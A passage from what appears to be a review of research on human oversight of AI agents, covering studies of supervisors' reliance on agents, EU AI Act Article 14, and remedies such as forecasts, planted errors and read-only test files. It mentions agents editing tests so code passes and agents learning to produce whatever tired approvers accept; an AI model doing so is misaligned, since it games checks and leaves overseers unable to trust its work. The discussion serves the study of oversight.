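- The result for faulty suggestions comes from an exploratory analysis with no correction for multiple comparisons.
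- The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions.
- In a pilot with eight people, those who had learned how the assistant worked accepted a smaller share of faulty suggestions.
- Only 42% of the group with more errors were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on accepting faulty suggestions but report no such check for errors in the finished letters.

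The experiment gives some reason to doubt that explaining a system is enough to improve oversight, but it is only weak evidence that the explanation does harm.

Experience could also make supervisors worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. They argue that agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and that people who must approve one request after another pay less attention and rely on shortcuts. For example, developers in a study they cite treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Supervisors also do less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the skill they need to recognize a bad step. If companies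 then train agents on careless approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people accept.

The claim about shortcuts fits the trust that participants placed in GPT-3.5's plans. The claims about lasting loss of skill and about training depend more on studies of other technologies and on reasoning about what could happen. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This is a good reason to expect overseeing agents to be harder than using a search engine, but people might still improve with practice. Faster approvals could also be a sensible response to a more reliable agent. To find out, researchers would have to follow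 supervisors over months and compare their approvals with what the agents did.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes some systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makes this partly a design requirement, because people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system's provider must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

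- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, including for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A coding agent fixing an ordinary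 bug would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 of the AI Act implicitly relies on overseers' predictions, because nobody can notice "unexpected performance" without first expecting something. It doesn't explicitly require anyone to test whether those predictions are accurate. It does single out automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. But a supervisor could be fully aware of that bias and still misjudge an agent's goal. The method of testing oversight is also still open. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment to find out whether people press it in time.

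### Remedies and the evidence for them

Repeated trials are worthwhile because a few clean runs can't rule out occasional failures, and researchers have found that agents' behavior varies between runs. No one has tested whether seeing repeated trials helps supervisors forecast an agent's behavior or intervene better. A developer could give the coding agent easy and hard bugs, several times each, and record how often the tests pass and how often the agent edits them. The results are useful only if the trials resemble the real work.

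Some experimental evidence supports checking an agent's actions and results as well as its plan. When He and colleagues let people approve or correct each action, correct results improved significantly on only one of six tasks, the trip task, where they rose from 6% to 23%. Letting people edit the plans was less reliable. It raised correct results on the currency task from none to between 10% and 13%, but people sometimes spoiled the alarm plan by editing it, and correct results on that task fell from 95% to 75% when they couldn't intervene later. Across all six tasks, people who could do both got 56% of results right, compared with 54% for people who could do neither, and they found the work more demanding.

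A supervisor could record a forecast before each run, such as a 20% chance that the agent will edit the test, and compare thirty such forecasts with what happened. A written forecast can't change to fit the result, as a later explanation can. This practice is untested for agents, but Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar one, in which overseers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation so that it doesn't influence them. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Rismani and colleagues used planted errors to measure oversight of a writing assistant, but none of these studies tested whether such checks make supervisors of agents more careful.

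Developers could instead design agents to behave as users expect, for example by keeping to an approved plan and asking before changing a test. This is also untested, though Tang and colleagues offer indirect support. Their participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it, and they wanted Operator to consult them when several options were reasonable. But frequent requests could lead to the careless approvals that worry Mitchell and colleagues, and users may not all expect the same behavior.

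Some expectations are easier to guarantee with ordinary software than by changing the agent. For example, if test files are read-only, the agent can't edit them, and a supervisor can concentrate on finding code written only to satisfy the tests.
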